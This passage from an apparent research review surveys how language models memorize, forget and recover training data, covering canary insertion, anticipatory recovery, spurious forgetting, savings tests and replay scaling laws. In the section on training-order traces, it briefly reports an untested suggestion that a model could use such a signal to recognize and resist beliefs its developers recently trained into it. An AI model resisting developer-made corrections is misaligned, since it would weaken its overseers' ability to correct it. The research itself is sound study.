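These older results, on models of at most 13 billion parameters, may conflict less than they seem to. Jagielski's and Tirumala's teams inserted new text at a known point in training and tracked it from there. Biderman and colleagues looked only at the finished model and counted the existing training text it could recite. Much of what a model can recite is text that appears many times, such as software licenses. If copies are scattered through the run, the position of any one copy is a poor guide to when the model last trained on that text.

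The speed of forgetting also affects how much of a run can show a recency effect. A Pythia run has 143,000 steps. If a model forgets a text seen once within about 10,000 steps, as it did with the canaries, only text from the last 7% of the run would show extra memorization, and all earlier text would look equally forgotten. The comparison is rough because the models and batch sizes differ. The falling learning rate at the end of most runs also works against a recency effect. Jagielski and colleagues found that an image classifier whose learning rate dropped tenfold at epoch 60 forgot examples inserted just before the drop much more slowly than examples inserted after it.

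The Poisson comparison is also a weak test for a gradual trend, because it pools the counts from all groups without regard to their order. Suppose the average count rose steadily from 4 per group at the start of training to 6 at the end. The variance of the pooled counts would be 5.33, compared with 5 for a constant rate, and this difference would be hard to see in the kind of plot Biderman and colleagues used.

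An example can also seem forgotten under one test and still be detectable under another. Jagielski and colleagues inserted examples into the training data of a small classifier of clothing images. An attacker who did not know the batch order gradually lost the ability to detect an inserted example, but one who knew the exact order and could replay the whole run still detected examples with 97% accuracy dozens of epochs later. The example still affected the weights, but the first attacker could not separate its effect from that of the later batches. For the simple problem of estimating an average by gradient descent, the team proved an upper bound on how well anyone who does not know the later batches can tell two training histories apart. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of later steps.

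### Text inserted at chosen points in pretraining

More recent experiments control when a text appears in training, and they favor a recency effect. *Hubble* (2025), which introduces a set of language models for research on memorization, compares models that received the same kinds of inserted text at different stages of pretraining. The researchers tested the models from four runs every 2,000 steps, up to step 48,000. Memorization of passages inserted 256 times rose until the last copy appeared and then declined. At the end of training, models that received insertions only early did worse on the memorization tests than models that received them only late.

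Models forgot even passages they had seen 256 times once the copies stopped appearing. Duplicates in ordinary web text recur throughout training and so act as a kind of replay, which may be why Biderman and colleagues found no effect of a passage's position in the training order.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) traces how the loss on memorized sequences changed as the Pythia models trained. For duplicated sequences, the team found that gradients from other training data often pointed in a conflicting direction and caused forgetting. They argue that this is why a model needs so many copies of such a sequence to memorize it. The lower layers were most involved in both memorizing and forgetting. By changing a small set of influential parameters, the team could remove memorized text from the final model.

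Text that a language model has forgotten can become extractable again later in training. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracks which email addresses attackers could extract from a model at successive checkpoints. Models immediately memorized more addresses near the beginning of training than later, but they forgot addresses throughout the run. Some forgotten addresses became extractable again at later checkpoints, and others first became extractable at steps that did not train on them. A test at a single checkpoint can therefore miss text that a later checkpoint would reveal. The researchers suggest that chance plays a larger part in what a model memorizes than people had assumed.

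It is not settled when in training a model memorizes most easily. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for more research on training dynamics, summarizes work from 2024 in which models memorized text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training. They had more unused capacity before that, but possibly did not yet represent language well enough to store exact sequences. In other work from the same year, memorization spiked at the end of training, and models forgot early data unless it appeared again. The paper also cites a finding that later checkpoints memorize new text more easily, which is hard to reconcile with an early peak. Predicting which sequences a large model will memorize, without training it, remains an open problem.

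### Changing a source's statistics late in training

Biderman and colleagues also used the Pythia models to study how late training data affects the statistics a model learns. They reran the last 7% of training for four models from saved checkpoints, with the same text in the same order except that feminine pronouns replaced masculine ones. They repeated the experiment with one model for the last 21% of training.

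On a test in which the model matches pronouns to occupations, every altered model chose the stereotyped answer less often than its original. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, had learned to favor stereotyped answers from the first 93% of the text, and the final 7% was enough to make it favor the opposite ones. A second test also showed less bias, though its results were noisy. General language-modeling performance hardly changed.

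This shows that a stable average over most of a long run can be easy to overturn. It does not establish that late text counts for more than early text, because no run used the altered text at the beginning for comparison. The altered text was also extreme, since it removed nearly all masculine pronouns.

### Forgetting slows with practice

How fast a model forgets depends on what it has already learned. In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) compared randomly initialized and pretrained language models of the same design. They sorted facts into 23 types, such as native languages and product manufacturers, with 10,000 facts per type and five differently worded sentences per fact. Each model trained on one type at a time, cycling through the types many times. After each type, the team tested the model on all the others.

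The models without pretraining often fell to zero accuracy on one type as soon as they trained on the next, and repeating the cycle hardly helped. When they kept some accuracy on an older type, it was usually because its answers were similar to those of the newest type. The correlation between this similarity and accuracy on the older type averaged more than 0.9 for almost every type. The pretrained models also forgot at first, but they retained more with each cycle and eventually kept all 23 types. Models with longer pretraining learned faster and retained more.

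Part of that advantage may come from prior knowledge. The facts were about the real world, and a model pretrained on web pages or an encyclopedia has probably seen some of them. Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training Pythia-1B on random strings of letters, which it could not have known in advance. They used up to 32 strings of 1,024 tokens each, training on one at a time for 50 epochs.

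In experiments by Speicher and colleagues, a language model memorized strings of letters one after another. It forgot old strings as it learned new ones, but it forgot the later strings more slowly. It also learned them faster. The first string took 29 epochs to reach 99% accuracy, while a string that came after 15 others took 8. The team does not know why. The speedup came in the phase when the model memorizes which letter goes where, rather than the earlier phase when it learns which letters to expect.

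*Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) describes a similar search in image networks. The researchers copied a network's weights after each of ten tasks, continued training the copies only on later tasks, and fitted curves to the decline in accuracy on the earlier ones. They expected forgetting to slow as networks gained experience, and the paper's subtitle describes the networks as ones that "naturally learn to learn and forget to forget".

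Cao and colleagues also saw pretrained models suddenly stop recalling a type of fact early in training and quickly recover it after training on an unrelated type, so a low score in such cases does not mean that the facts are gone.

### Regaining a document before it returns

When training repeats texts in a fixed order, a model can recover a forgotten text before it trains on that text again. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-1B on 100 news articles that were not in its pretraining data. The model took ten gradient steps on each article in turn and repeated the whole list in the same order for five epochs.

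The loss on the first article fell while the model trained on it and rose as the model moved on to others, which is ordinary forgetting. In the second epoch, however, the loss peaked around article 60 and then began to fall. By the time the model returned to the first article, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. The same happened for the other articles, and Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery. When they shuffled the articles in each epoch, the loss kept rising until the model trained on the first article again.

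They measure the effect with a recovery score,

(L_max − L_before) / (L_max − L_after)

where L_after is the loss just after training on a document, L_max is the highest loss before the document returns, and L_before is the loss immediately before it returns. If the loss falls to 1.0 during training, climbs to 2.5 and is 1.6 when the document returns, the score is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6.

Larger models recovered more, with a sharp increase between 160 million and 410 million parameters. Pretraining helped, though large models with random initial weights also recovered. The effect was stronger with more gradient steps per document, shorter documents and the Adam optimizer, all of which help a model fit each document before moving on. With only one step per document, a slight effect remained if the learning rate was higher.

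The model never read two articles together, so it could not have learned from the text itself which one came next. Yang and colleagues suggest that neighboring articles come to have similar internal representations, and they built a small simulation to show how. Each document is a point xᵢ, a matrix P converts it into an internal representation Pxᵢ, and a vector w holds whatever the model is currently fitted to. In the simplest version the loss is

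½ ‖Pxᵢ − w‖²

P changes more slowly than w. After training on document 1, w equals that document's representation, Px₁. When document 2 arrives, the update to P moves Px₂ slightly toward w, which still equals Px₁, and then w jumps to Px₂. Over many cycles, each document's representation moves closer to that of the document before it, and the first document's moves closer to the last one's. The representations end up in a ring, in training order. As training nears the end of the list, w approaches Px₁ again, so the loss on document 1 falls before the model trains on it again.

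In the real model, the last-layer weights followed a similar spiral path, completing one turn per epoch. Training on an article also helped with the preceding one nearly as much as with the following one. The simulation does not explain why language models show the effect more strongly than image models.

Training in a fixed order also gave a lower loss on each article when it came up. Averaged over epochs two to five, the loss was 0.25 to 0.48 lower than with shuffling, depending on the model. This matters for a system that learns continually in a repetitive environment, but it does not show that the final model is better. Ordinary pretraining does not repeat its text in a fixed cycle, so anticipatory recovery probably has little effect there.

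### A trace of when the model learned something

A model's internal activity may depend on when it learned a fact, even if later training leaves that fact intact. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about 16,000 historical people. They replaced every name with a random alias so that the model could not use prior knowledge about the people. They split the people into six groups and trained the model on one group at a time, for five epochs each.

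Afterward, they asked the model a kind of question that was not in the training data, such as what an alias means, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other for the first and sixth groups, which gave a direction in activation space. When they projected all six averages onto a plane containing that direction, the averages lay roughly on a straight line, in the exact order the groups were trained on. The same direction worked for four separate fine-tuning runs on different data, which suggests that it already existed in the pretrained model.

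The averages form a line only in that projection, and the groups overlap considerably. To find out whether the signal is strong enough to date a single alias, the team trained linear probes to tell the first group from the sixth. The probes were right more than 90% of the time on aliases they had not trained on, where guessing would score 50%. They were less accurate at telling adjacent groups apart, especially early ones.

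The team then tested whether the model itself could use this information. They took a model fine-tuned on two groups instead of six and trained it further to answer which stage an alias came from. It was right 79.8% of the time on aliases left out of this further training, where guessing would again give 50%. The model needed explicit training to do this, so the result does not show that it ordinarily uses the information.

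Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested in several experiments what the direction represents. When they trained the model again on one of the earlier groups, that group moved to the most recent end, so the direction does not simply record when the model was first trained on a group. Training on a group for fifteen epochs instead of five also moved that group further toward the recent end. Groups that the model had not yet trained on lay at the opposite end, so the direction may partly reflect how familiar the model is with a name.

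The team then trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six groups shuffled together, which made every group equally recent. The averages moved closer together but stayed in their original order, which recency alone can't explain. The probes' accuracy in telling the first group from the sixth fell to about 63% and then changed little. With a more natural set of aliases and sentences, it fell from about 80% to about 60%. When the groups were mixed from the start, the probes did no better than guessing, so the remaining signal came from the original order. Shuffled training doesn't reward the model for keeping the distinction, but it may not penalize the model for keeping it either.

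A probe with 63% accuracy is only somewhat better than chance for any one alias. The signal also concerns people rather than individual training examples. In a variant where each person appeared in both stages but with different questions, probes identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and shuffled training removed that signal completely.

Simple differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence do not fully explain the effect. After the team matched the two groups on 13 such statistics, the probes still worked at most positions in the text. The effect also appeared in three Qwen2.5 models, in Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, and with only one pass through each stage's data. All of these were fine-tuning experiments on models of at most 8 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the order of pretraining data leaves a similar trace.

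None of this measures how well the model remembers each group, so it is not evidence that the model forgets early data or prefers recent data when the two conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a model could use the signal to recognize and resist beliefs that developers had recently trained into it, but they did not test this.

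## Telling hidden knowledge from lost knowledge after sequential fine-tuning

A model's accuracy on old material can fall because later training erased or degraded what the model stored, which is genuine forgetting. It can also fall when the information is still in the weights but no longer reaches the output. This is apparent forgetting, which many papers call spurious forgetting. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two, so researchers need other tests.

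### Catastrophic interference and savings

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network 17 sums in which one of the numbers was 1, such as 4 + 1, and then taught it the sums with a 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by round 15. McCloskey and Cohen called this sudden loss catastrophic interference. People, by contrast, forget a first list of word pairs gradually when they learn a second.

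These early studies used a strict measure that counted an item as forgotten unless every output unit was within 0.5 of its correct value. If the correct value is 1, a unit that slips from 0.55 to 0.45 turns a remembered item into a forgotten one, although very little has changed.

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, used a more sensitive measure, which the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus had introduced in 1885 to study human memory. It compares the effort of relearning with the effort of learning:

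savings = (steps to learn − steps to relearn) / steps to learn

If a network needed 200 steps to learn a set of sums and needs 50 to relearn them, the savings are 150/200, or 75%. If it needs 200 steps again, the savings are zero, and the first round of learning left nothing useful behind. Murre and Chessa (2022) prove in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* that the savings score does not depend on how strongly the learner first encoded the material or on how long learning took.

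Hetherington and Seidenberg found that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, but later work found cases in which they could not. French describes a similar contrast in rats, which learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had learned the 8-second one, so there was no sign of savings from the earlier training. Rats that had first learned both intervals together switched back quickly.

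Savings can also build up with practice. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, an image network forgot less of a task each time it relearned that task, and by the last few rounds it forgot almost none of the first task. The second task strongly disrupted the first, but later tasks did not cause the same disruption. Experiments with only two tasks, which are common in this field, may therefore exaggerate forgetting.

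### Separating memory from familiarity

A model may relearn a fact quickly without remembering it, because it is already familiar with the name, the possible answers or the form of the question. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separated these effects using 576 invented facts, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium. Copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B had one of three histories with each fact:

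- In the learned history, the model trained on the fact itself.
- In the control history, it trained on the same name and the same answer, but never together.
- In the wrong-answer history, it trained on the same question with a false answer.

Zhou rotated the facts through the histories, so that each fact appeared in all three. Every copy then trained on a stream of about 3,000 new facts, without replay. After 100 steps of this, Zhou retrained the copies on each old fact separately and recorded how many steps they took to give the correct answer 90% probability among eight options.

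For facts the model had never seen, the median was 3.7 to 4.0 steps. Models with the learned history needed about 0.69 fewer steps than models with the control history, a saving of about 18%. The wrong-answer history gave no advantage over the control, so practice with the question does not seem to explain the result. In all three seeds, models with the learned history also improved faster in the first 16 steps of relearning.

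The savings are small, and they apply to one model and one learning rate. Forgetting was also only partial after 100 steps, because models that had learned the correct answer still favored it more than the control models did. The relearning advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference statistically. An attempt to force deeper forgetting made models with the two histories look alike, but only by ruining their ability to predict text.

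Zhou had planned to compare the training histories at a point where the models behaved almost identically, with a difference of at most 0.03 on the chosen measure. This limit turned out to be unreachable, because two models with the same history and different seeds already differed by 0.040. A test that needs matched models should therefore start by measuring how much models differ when only the seed changes.

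### Training on half of the old facts

Relearning can also teach a model something it has lost or never knew, so a high score on the same questions used for retraining is not evidence that the model had kept the knowledge. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai et al., 2025) avoids this problem by retraining on half of the old questions and testing on the other half. When the facts are unrelated, such as the birthdays of invented people, retraining can restore the model's ability to answer that type of question but can't teach it the held-out answers. On the held-out half, a model that has lost the facts should score close to zero, and one that still stores them should score close to 100%.

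In one experiment, researchers pretrained a small model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of a planned 62,500 steps, then slowly rose to about 20%.

To test for hidden knowledge, they took checkpoints from throughout this training and trained each for one epoch on half of the old questions. Accuracy on the other half was nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and 96% at the end of training on the new people. These recovered scores are based on the whole answer being correct, while the 10% is based only on the first token, so the gap would be at least as large if both used the same measure.

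Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of task alignment, the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task. Their evidence comes from comparing weight changes at different stages. The first 150 steps on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier question training had, which suggests that these steps were undoing that training. Later steps changed the lower layers in almost perpendicular directions. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) gives a related explanation, in which the damage affects the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the deeper representations intact.

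The half-and-half test works for unrelated facts but not for general skills. A model trained on half of a set of long-division problems may solve the other half because it has just learned long division. For skills, researchers need to give the same retraining to a comparison model that never had the ability.

A low score is also hard to interpret. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which had memorized biographies in a fixed format, would have failed this test even though they could recite them.

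### Prompts, probes and reversed weight changes

Another test changes the prompt instead of the weights. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) restored lost capabilities this way in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. A model has to infer from the prompt which task it faces, and fine-tuning on one task can make it treat other prompts as that task too. A tester might therefore ask for the old task in a form that looks less like the fine-tuning data, for example in another language.

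A prompt that elicits an ability is good evidence that the model still has it, provided that the prompt does not give away the answer or make it easier to guess, as a list of possible answers does. If no prompt works, the tester may not have found the right one.

Researchers can also look for the old knowledge in the model's internal activations. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of deep networks in which linear probes could often still solve old tasks that the networks' outputs no longer solved. But a probe trains on labeled examples of the old task, so it may learn the task from general-purpose features. Testing the same kind of probe on a network that never learned the task would show how much of the score comes from the probe. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network can still use the information the probe finds.

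A further option is to undo part of the weight change. Undoing all of it would restore the old model and remove everything it learned since, so the test is informative only if the new knowledge mostly survives. Zheng and colleagues subtracted a scaled-down copy of the changes from the early epochs on the new people:

θ_edited = θ − αΔ

where θ stands for the current weights, Δ for the early change and α for the fraction removed. Without the edit, the model answered 11% of the old questions. The best edits raised this to 23% while keeping accuracy on the new people above 99%, or to 31% at a cost of about 4 points on the new people. Retraining on half of the old questions had already shown that nearly all of the knowledge was still there, so this edit missed most of it.

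### A collapse that reverses without replay

Palit and colleagues found a case in which further training on new facts alone brings back hidden knowledge. They pretrained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as birthplace or employer, they gave half of the possible answers to group A and the other half to group B. The model learned both groups perfectly. They then trained it, without replay, on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

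Recall of the facts about group A fell from about 100% to 53% by step 30. It then recovered to 93%, although no one from group A appeared in training again, and eventually declined to about 75%. Recall of the facts about group B hardly changed during the first drop. In a simpler transformer with only attention layers, recall for group A fell as low as 12%.

When the new people's answers came from both halves, and so overlapped with those of both groups, recall of A and B declined slowly from the start instead of collapsing suddenly and then recovering. In the transformer with the full set of layers, recall had fallen to 94% after 1,000 steps.

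To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a network with just two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂. Each fact has a key, which represents the question, and a value, which is the answer. The key is

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

where μ is the same for all facts, e is specific to one fact, and α is the share of the key that all facts have in common. For biographies, the shared part corresponds to the wording that questions about one attribute have in common, and the specific part to the person's name. W₁ turns the key into a hidden state h. The network then normalizes h, which means rescaling it to a fixed length, and W₂ turns the result into a score for each answer.

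Training on new facts changes W₁, and this moves the hidden states of old facts that the model is not training on. Their approximate speed and direction are

dh/dt ≈ −αδ̄

where δ̄ is the average gradient of the new facts' losses with respect to their hidden states. In words, every old state moves in the direction that reduces the average error on the new facts, and it moves faster when the keys have more in common. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old states shift together and their positions relative to one another barely change.

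The new answers all lie in one half of the vocabulary, so the average error pushes every state toward that half, and recall falls for facts whose answers lie in the other half. When recall was lowest, the small network recalled only 17% of the facts in group A, but for 93% of the group's facts it still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half. Because the network could still tell the old facts apart, the collapse was a loss of access to them.

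The shift happens quickly because all the new facts contribute to it. In the simulations, α was 0.5 and there were 128 new facts, so the average error affected every state with a weight of 0.5, while each new fact's own error affected its own state with a weight of only 1/128, or about 0.008.

Normalization explains the recovery. Suppose the part of a hidden state that identifies the fact has length 1, and the shared shift adds a perpendicular part of length 2. The total length is then √5, so rescaling the state to length 1 shrinks the identifying part to about 0.45. A larger shift shrinks it further.

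Let s be the size of the shift and σ the length of the identifying part. The shift grows when

σγ_shared − sγ_individual

is positive and shrinks when it is negative. Here γ_shared measures how strongly the shared direction favors the new facts' correct answers over the network's current predictions, and γ_individual measures the same for their identifying parts. At first the network confidently gives wrong answers to the new questions, so γ_individual is negative, and weakening the identifying parts reduces the error. With σ = 1, s = 2, γ_shared = 0 and γ_individual = −1, the expression is +2, and the shift grows. Once the network has learned the new facts, their identifying parts point to the right answers. If γ_individual rises to +1, the expression becomes −2, and training reverses the shift. The old facts then become readable again.

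Removing any one of three ingredients broke the sequence of collapse, recovery and erosion:

- With less shared structure in the keys, the collapse weakened until only gradual forgetting remained.
- With new answers drawn from the whole vocabulary, there was again only gradual forgetting. The old states still moved together, but the push toward the half with the new answers was ten times smaller.
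- Without normalization, or with a different nonlinear function in its place, the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

Two experiments on the transformers support the same explanation. Subtracting the average change in the answer scores of group A's facts raised recall at the bottom of the collapse from 53% to 99%. In the attention-only transformer, the bottom came anywhere from step 34 to step 100 depending on the learning rate and batch size, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts at that point. Recovery therefore depends on how well the model has learned the new facts, not on the number of steps. With fewer new people, recovery began after the model had learned a larger share of the facts about them. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper.

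Palit and colleagues suggest that this shift may be one form of the lost task alignment that Zheng and colleagues described. It is probably not the only form. Zheng and colleagues drew their old and new people from one dataset, so the new answers were probably not concentrated in one part of the vocabulary. Without retraining on old questions, accuracy recovered to only about 20%.

### Removing one direction from the weight change

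Researchers have less control over the shared structure of facts in a pretrained language model. To test whether the same thing happens in such a model, Palit and colleagues took 422 facts that OLMo 2 1B could already recall and fine-tuned the model on new facts whose answers did not overlap with them. In one set of runs, the new facts assigned invented people random employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. In the other, they linked real but little-known products to their manufacturers.

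Recall of the old facts first rose from 87% to about 93%, although none of them appeared in the fine-tuning data. The model initially got 54 facts wrong in this test. For 47 of them, it already ranked the correct answer first among the possible answers, but preferred some other continuation of the sentence. Fine-tuning on statements of fact taught it to give an answer instead. A model can therefore score poorly on facts it knows, even before it has forgotten anything.

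Recall then fell. For invented people, it partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, but for real products it kept falling, because a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer. The shared direction remained useful for choosing among the new answers, so training could reduce the loss without reversing the shift.

To undo the shift, Palit and colleagues computed the total change in each of the model's 112 main weight matrices since fine-tuning began. They then removed each change's top singular direction, the single pattern that accounts for the largest part of it. In a typical matrix, this pattern made up about 15% of the change's squared size.

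| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled, as trained | Old facts recalled, direction removed | New facts recalled, as trained | New facts recalled, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect on the old facts. The edit makes the model recall fewer of the new facts, so it might simply return the model to an earlier point in fine-tuning. To check this, Palit and colleagues compared the edited and unedited models at equal accuracy on the new products. At 34% accuracy, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%. At 66%, the figures were 79% and 72%. The unedited model did not match the edited one on both measures at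 any point in ordinary training.

The experiment used one language model, and the two kinds of new facts differ in other ways besides whether the subject hints at the answer. Palit and colleagues expect the recovery to be weaker on real data than in their deliberately extreme small network, although the collapse may be more general.

### Hidden and eroded facts in the same model

The slow erosion has a different cause from the collapse. Besides the shared shift, each new fact moves each old state slightly, by an amount that depends on how much the two facts' specific keys overlap. These small changes differ between old facts, and nothing in training reverses them, so they accumulate for as long as the model makes errors on the new facts. When the small network got an old fact from group A wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer of a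 random new fact. This suggests genuine forgetting, because new associations are altering particular old ones.

This erosion caused most of the loss in group B, because the answers to its facts were in the half that the shift favored. Removing the shared shift barely improved recall of these facts. Genuine forgetting is therefore a greater risk when new material uses the same answers as the old, even though accuracy drops less.

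A single accuracy figure can combine both kinds of forgetting. The small network recalled essentially all the facts in group A at the start, but only 55% after about 1,000 steps. Removing the part of the weight change that acts on the shared key direction raised recall to 91%. About 36 of the 45 points lost were therefore hidden knowledge, and about 9 were due to erosion or to something else the edit did not undo.

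Replay also affects hidden and lost knowledge differently. When Palit and colleagues replayed 16 of the 128 old facts during fine-tuning, this raised recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50% at the lowest point of the collapse, but only from 54% to 62% after 3,000 steps. Training on some old facts counteracts a shift that all of them share, which may be why retraining on half of the old questions restored the other half in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. It does little for an old fact that new associations have altered individually.

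Preventing the shift did not improve recall in the long run. Palit and colleagues prevented the collapse by removing the shared direction from every update to W₁ during fine-tuning, but after 5,000 steps the network recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning.

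## What makes an earlier-learned capability survive later training

Two models can score equally well on a skill and still lose different amounts of it in later training, because the skill can depend on different weights in each model. Suppose a model's output on music text depends on the sum of two weights, s and u, and its loss there is ½(s + u − 1)². Later training on chemistry text moves s to 0 but leaves u unchanged, because the output on chemistry text does not depend on u. The model keeps only the part of the skill that came from u.

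| | Weights before | Music loss before | Weights after | Music loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | s = 1, u = 0 | 0 | s = 0, u = 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | s = 0.2, u = 0.8 | 0 | s = 0, u = 0.8 | 0.02 |

Before the chemistry training, models A and B would score the same on any test on music text. They differ only in where they store the skill, which can depend on how each model learned it.

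### Early exposure

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, looked for this difference in real language models. They pretrained each model on general web text, trained it further on a smaller target dataset (the post-training stage), and then fine-tuned it on a third dataset, as a later user might. The target dataset was either music text or FLAN, a collection of instruction examples. The third dataset was chemistry text or whichever of those two the model had not yet trained on.

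Most of the models had 135 million parameters and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens, while the larger ones had 1 billion parameters and were pretrained on 20 billion. The team varied λ, the fraction of the target dataset that they also mixed into pretraining. With a music dataset of 300 million tokens and λ = 0.5, pretraining includes 150 million music tokens, or about 1.5% of the 10 billion. The highest value, λ = 1, means one full pass through the dataset during pretraining.

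In the first experiment, each model was post-trained on music until its loss on held-out music text stopped improving, at which point the loss was nearly the same for every λ. After fine-tuning on chemistry, models with a higher λ had a lower music loss. This held for music datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens.

A higher λ also meant more music training in total, so a second experiment fixed the total at one pass, with a share λ of the music in pretraining and the rest in post-training. Moving music into pretraining now raised the music loss right after post-training but lowered it after the chemistry stage. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best allocation lies between the two extremes. That is reasonable for a developer who cares about the model both at release and after further training. The evidence supports this conclusion less well for retention alone, since they also report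 that retention kept improving as λ rose.

A low learning rate in the last stage preserves old skills but teaches new ones less well, so comparing recipes at a single rate could favor one by accident. The team therefore tried many settings for the second and third stages and compared the best trade-offs each recipe achieved. In the 135-million-parameter model, early exposure improved the trade-off in all four combinations of datasets and also preserved general web text better. In the 1-billion-parameter model, early exposure helped again on music and on Tulu 3, a modern mixture of instruction data. On FLAN, it did not noticeably improve the trade-off between retaining the instruction data and learning the new data.

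All of these results are losses on held-out text. Feng and colleagues chose loss because models this small score near chance on most tasks, while loss changes smoothly enough to show small differences. But a lower music loss does not measure how much usable skill survived. Each value of λ also needs its own pretraining run, and the settings for the 1-billion-parameter models list a single seed, so chance could explain some of the differences at that size. Chance is less likely to explain the steady trend across five values of λ and three dataset sizes.

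The team also looked for a similar pattern in OLMo 2 7B. They fine-tuned its instruction-tuned version on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured how much the loss rose on 50,000 examples from its earlier instruction training. The loss rose less on familiar examples, meaning those the base model had already predicted well. Among examples with equal loss just before the chemistry stage, it rose about a quarter as much on the familiar ones as on the unfamiliar ones. This is a correlation, and the base model may have a low loss on a text because the text is easy to predict, not because the model trained on something like it. Instruction tuning had also lowered the loss more on the unfamiliar examples, so their loss could rise more if the chemistry training partly undid that tuning.

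### A possible mechanism

To explain the result, Feng and colleagues borrow Springer and colleagues' two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest features first. They distinguish three kinds of feature:

- Invariant features have the same strength in the data of all three stages.
- Inconsistent features need a greater strength for the target data than for the pretraining or later data.
- Specialized features matter only for the target data, and the other two datasets never activate them.

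If pretraining includes no target data, as with model A, the specialized features remain at zero through both pretraining and post-training, because each layer's gradient for a feature is proportional to the other layer's weight for it. The network can then fit the target data only by changing the inconsistent features, and later fine-tuning changes them back.

If a share α of the pretraining data is target data, a specialized feature of strength β has an effective strength of αβ during pretraining. With β = 10 and α = 3%, the effective strength is 0.3, so the network learns the specialized feature before an inconsistent feature of strength 0.2. Later fine-tuning produces no gradient for the specialized feature, so it does not change, just as u did not change during the chemistry training in model B.

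The formal proof has a gap. It assumes that

αβ > (1 − α)σ_pre + ασ_post

where σ_pre and σ_post are the strengths of an inconsistent feature in the pretraining and target data. It also assumes that σ_post exceeds σ_pre by more than a constant c, and that β is less than c/2. The last two assumptions make σ_post larger than 2β, so the right-hand side is always larger than 2αβ and the inequality can never hold. Dropping the limit on β seems to repair the argument, because the final step needs only that post-training fits its target closely enough. Even then, the explanation depends on later data that never uses the specialized features, and real chemistry or instruction text may well use some of them.

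### How much replay is enough

Only the developer who pretrains a model can give it early exposure, but anyone who fine-tunes it later can use replay if they have suitable old data. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) used 1,500 fine-tuning runs to measure how much replay is needed. They tested five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 new domains, with 300,000 to 30 million tokens of new text. Replayed web text made up 0% to 5% of the fine-tuning mix. They stopped each run where loss on the new domain was lowest and measured how far loss on general web text had risen.

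A replay share of 1% prevented most of the forgetting and hardly changed the loss on the new domain. The rise in web-text loss closely followed

A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

where D is the number of new tokens, N the number of parameters and p the replay share. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each domain (α and β here have nothing to do with the linear network). A large B means that a little replay goes a long way.

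The table applies the published constants to 30 million new tokens. It leaves out E, which adds about 0.05 to 0.06 in every case.

| New data | 41M parameters, no replay | 41M, 1% replay | 1.27B, no replay | 1.27B, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial mathematics problems | 1.76 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| GitHub code | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.013 |
| Wikipedia | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.010 |

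The mathematics problems, which look least like web text, cause the most forgetting and benefit most from replay. Wikipedia is closer to web text and causes little forgetting. The smallest differences in the table are within the law's average error of about half a percent of the loss. Bethune and colleagues attribute the constant E to the learning rate. Fine-tuning at a rate above the final pretraining rate cancels some of the gain from lowering the rate during pretraining, even if all the data is old.

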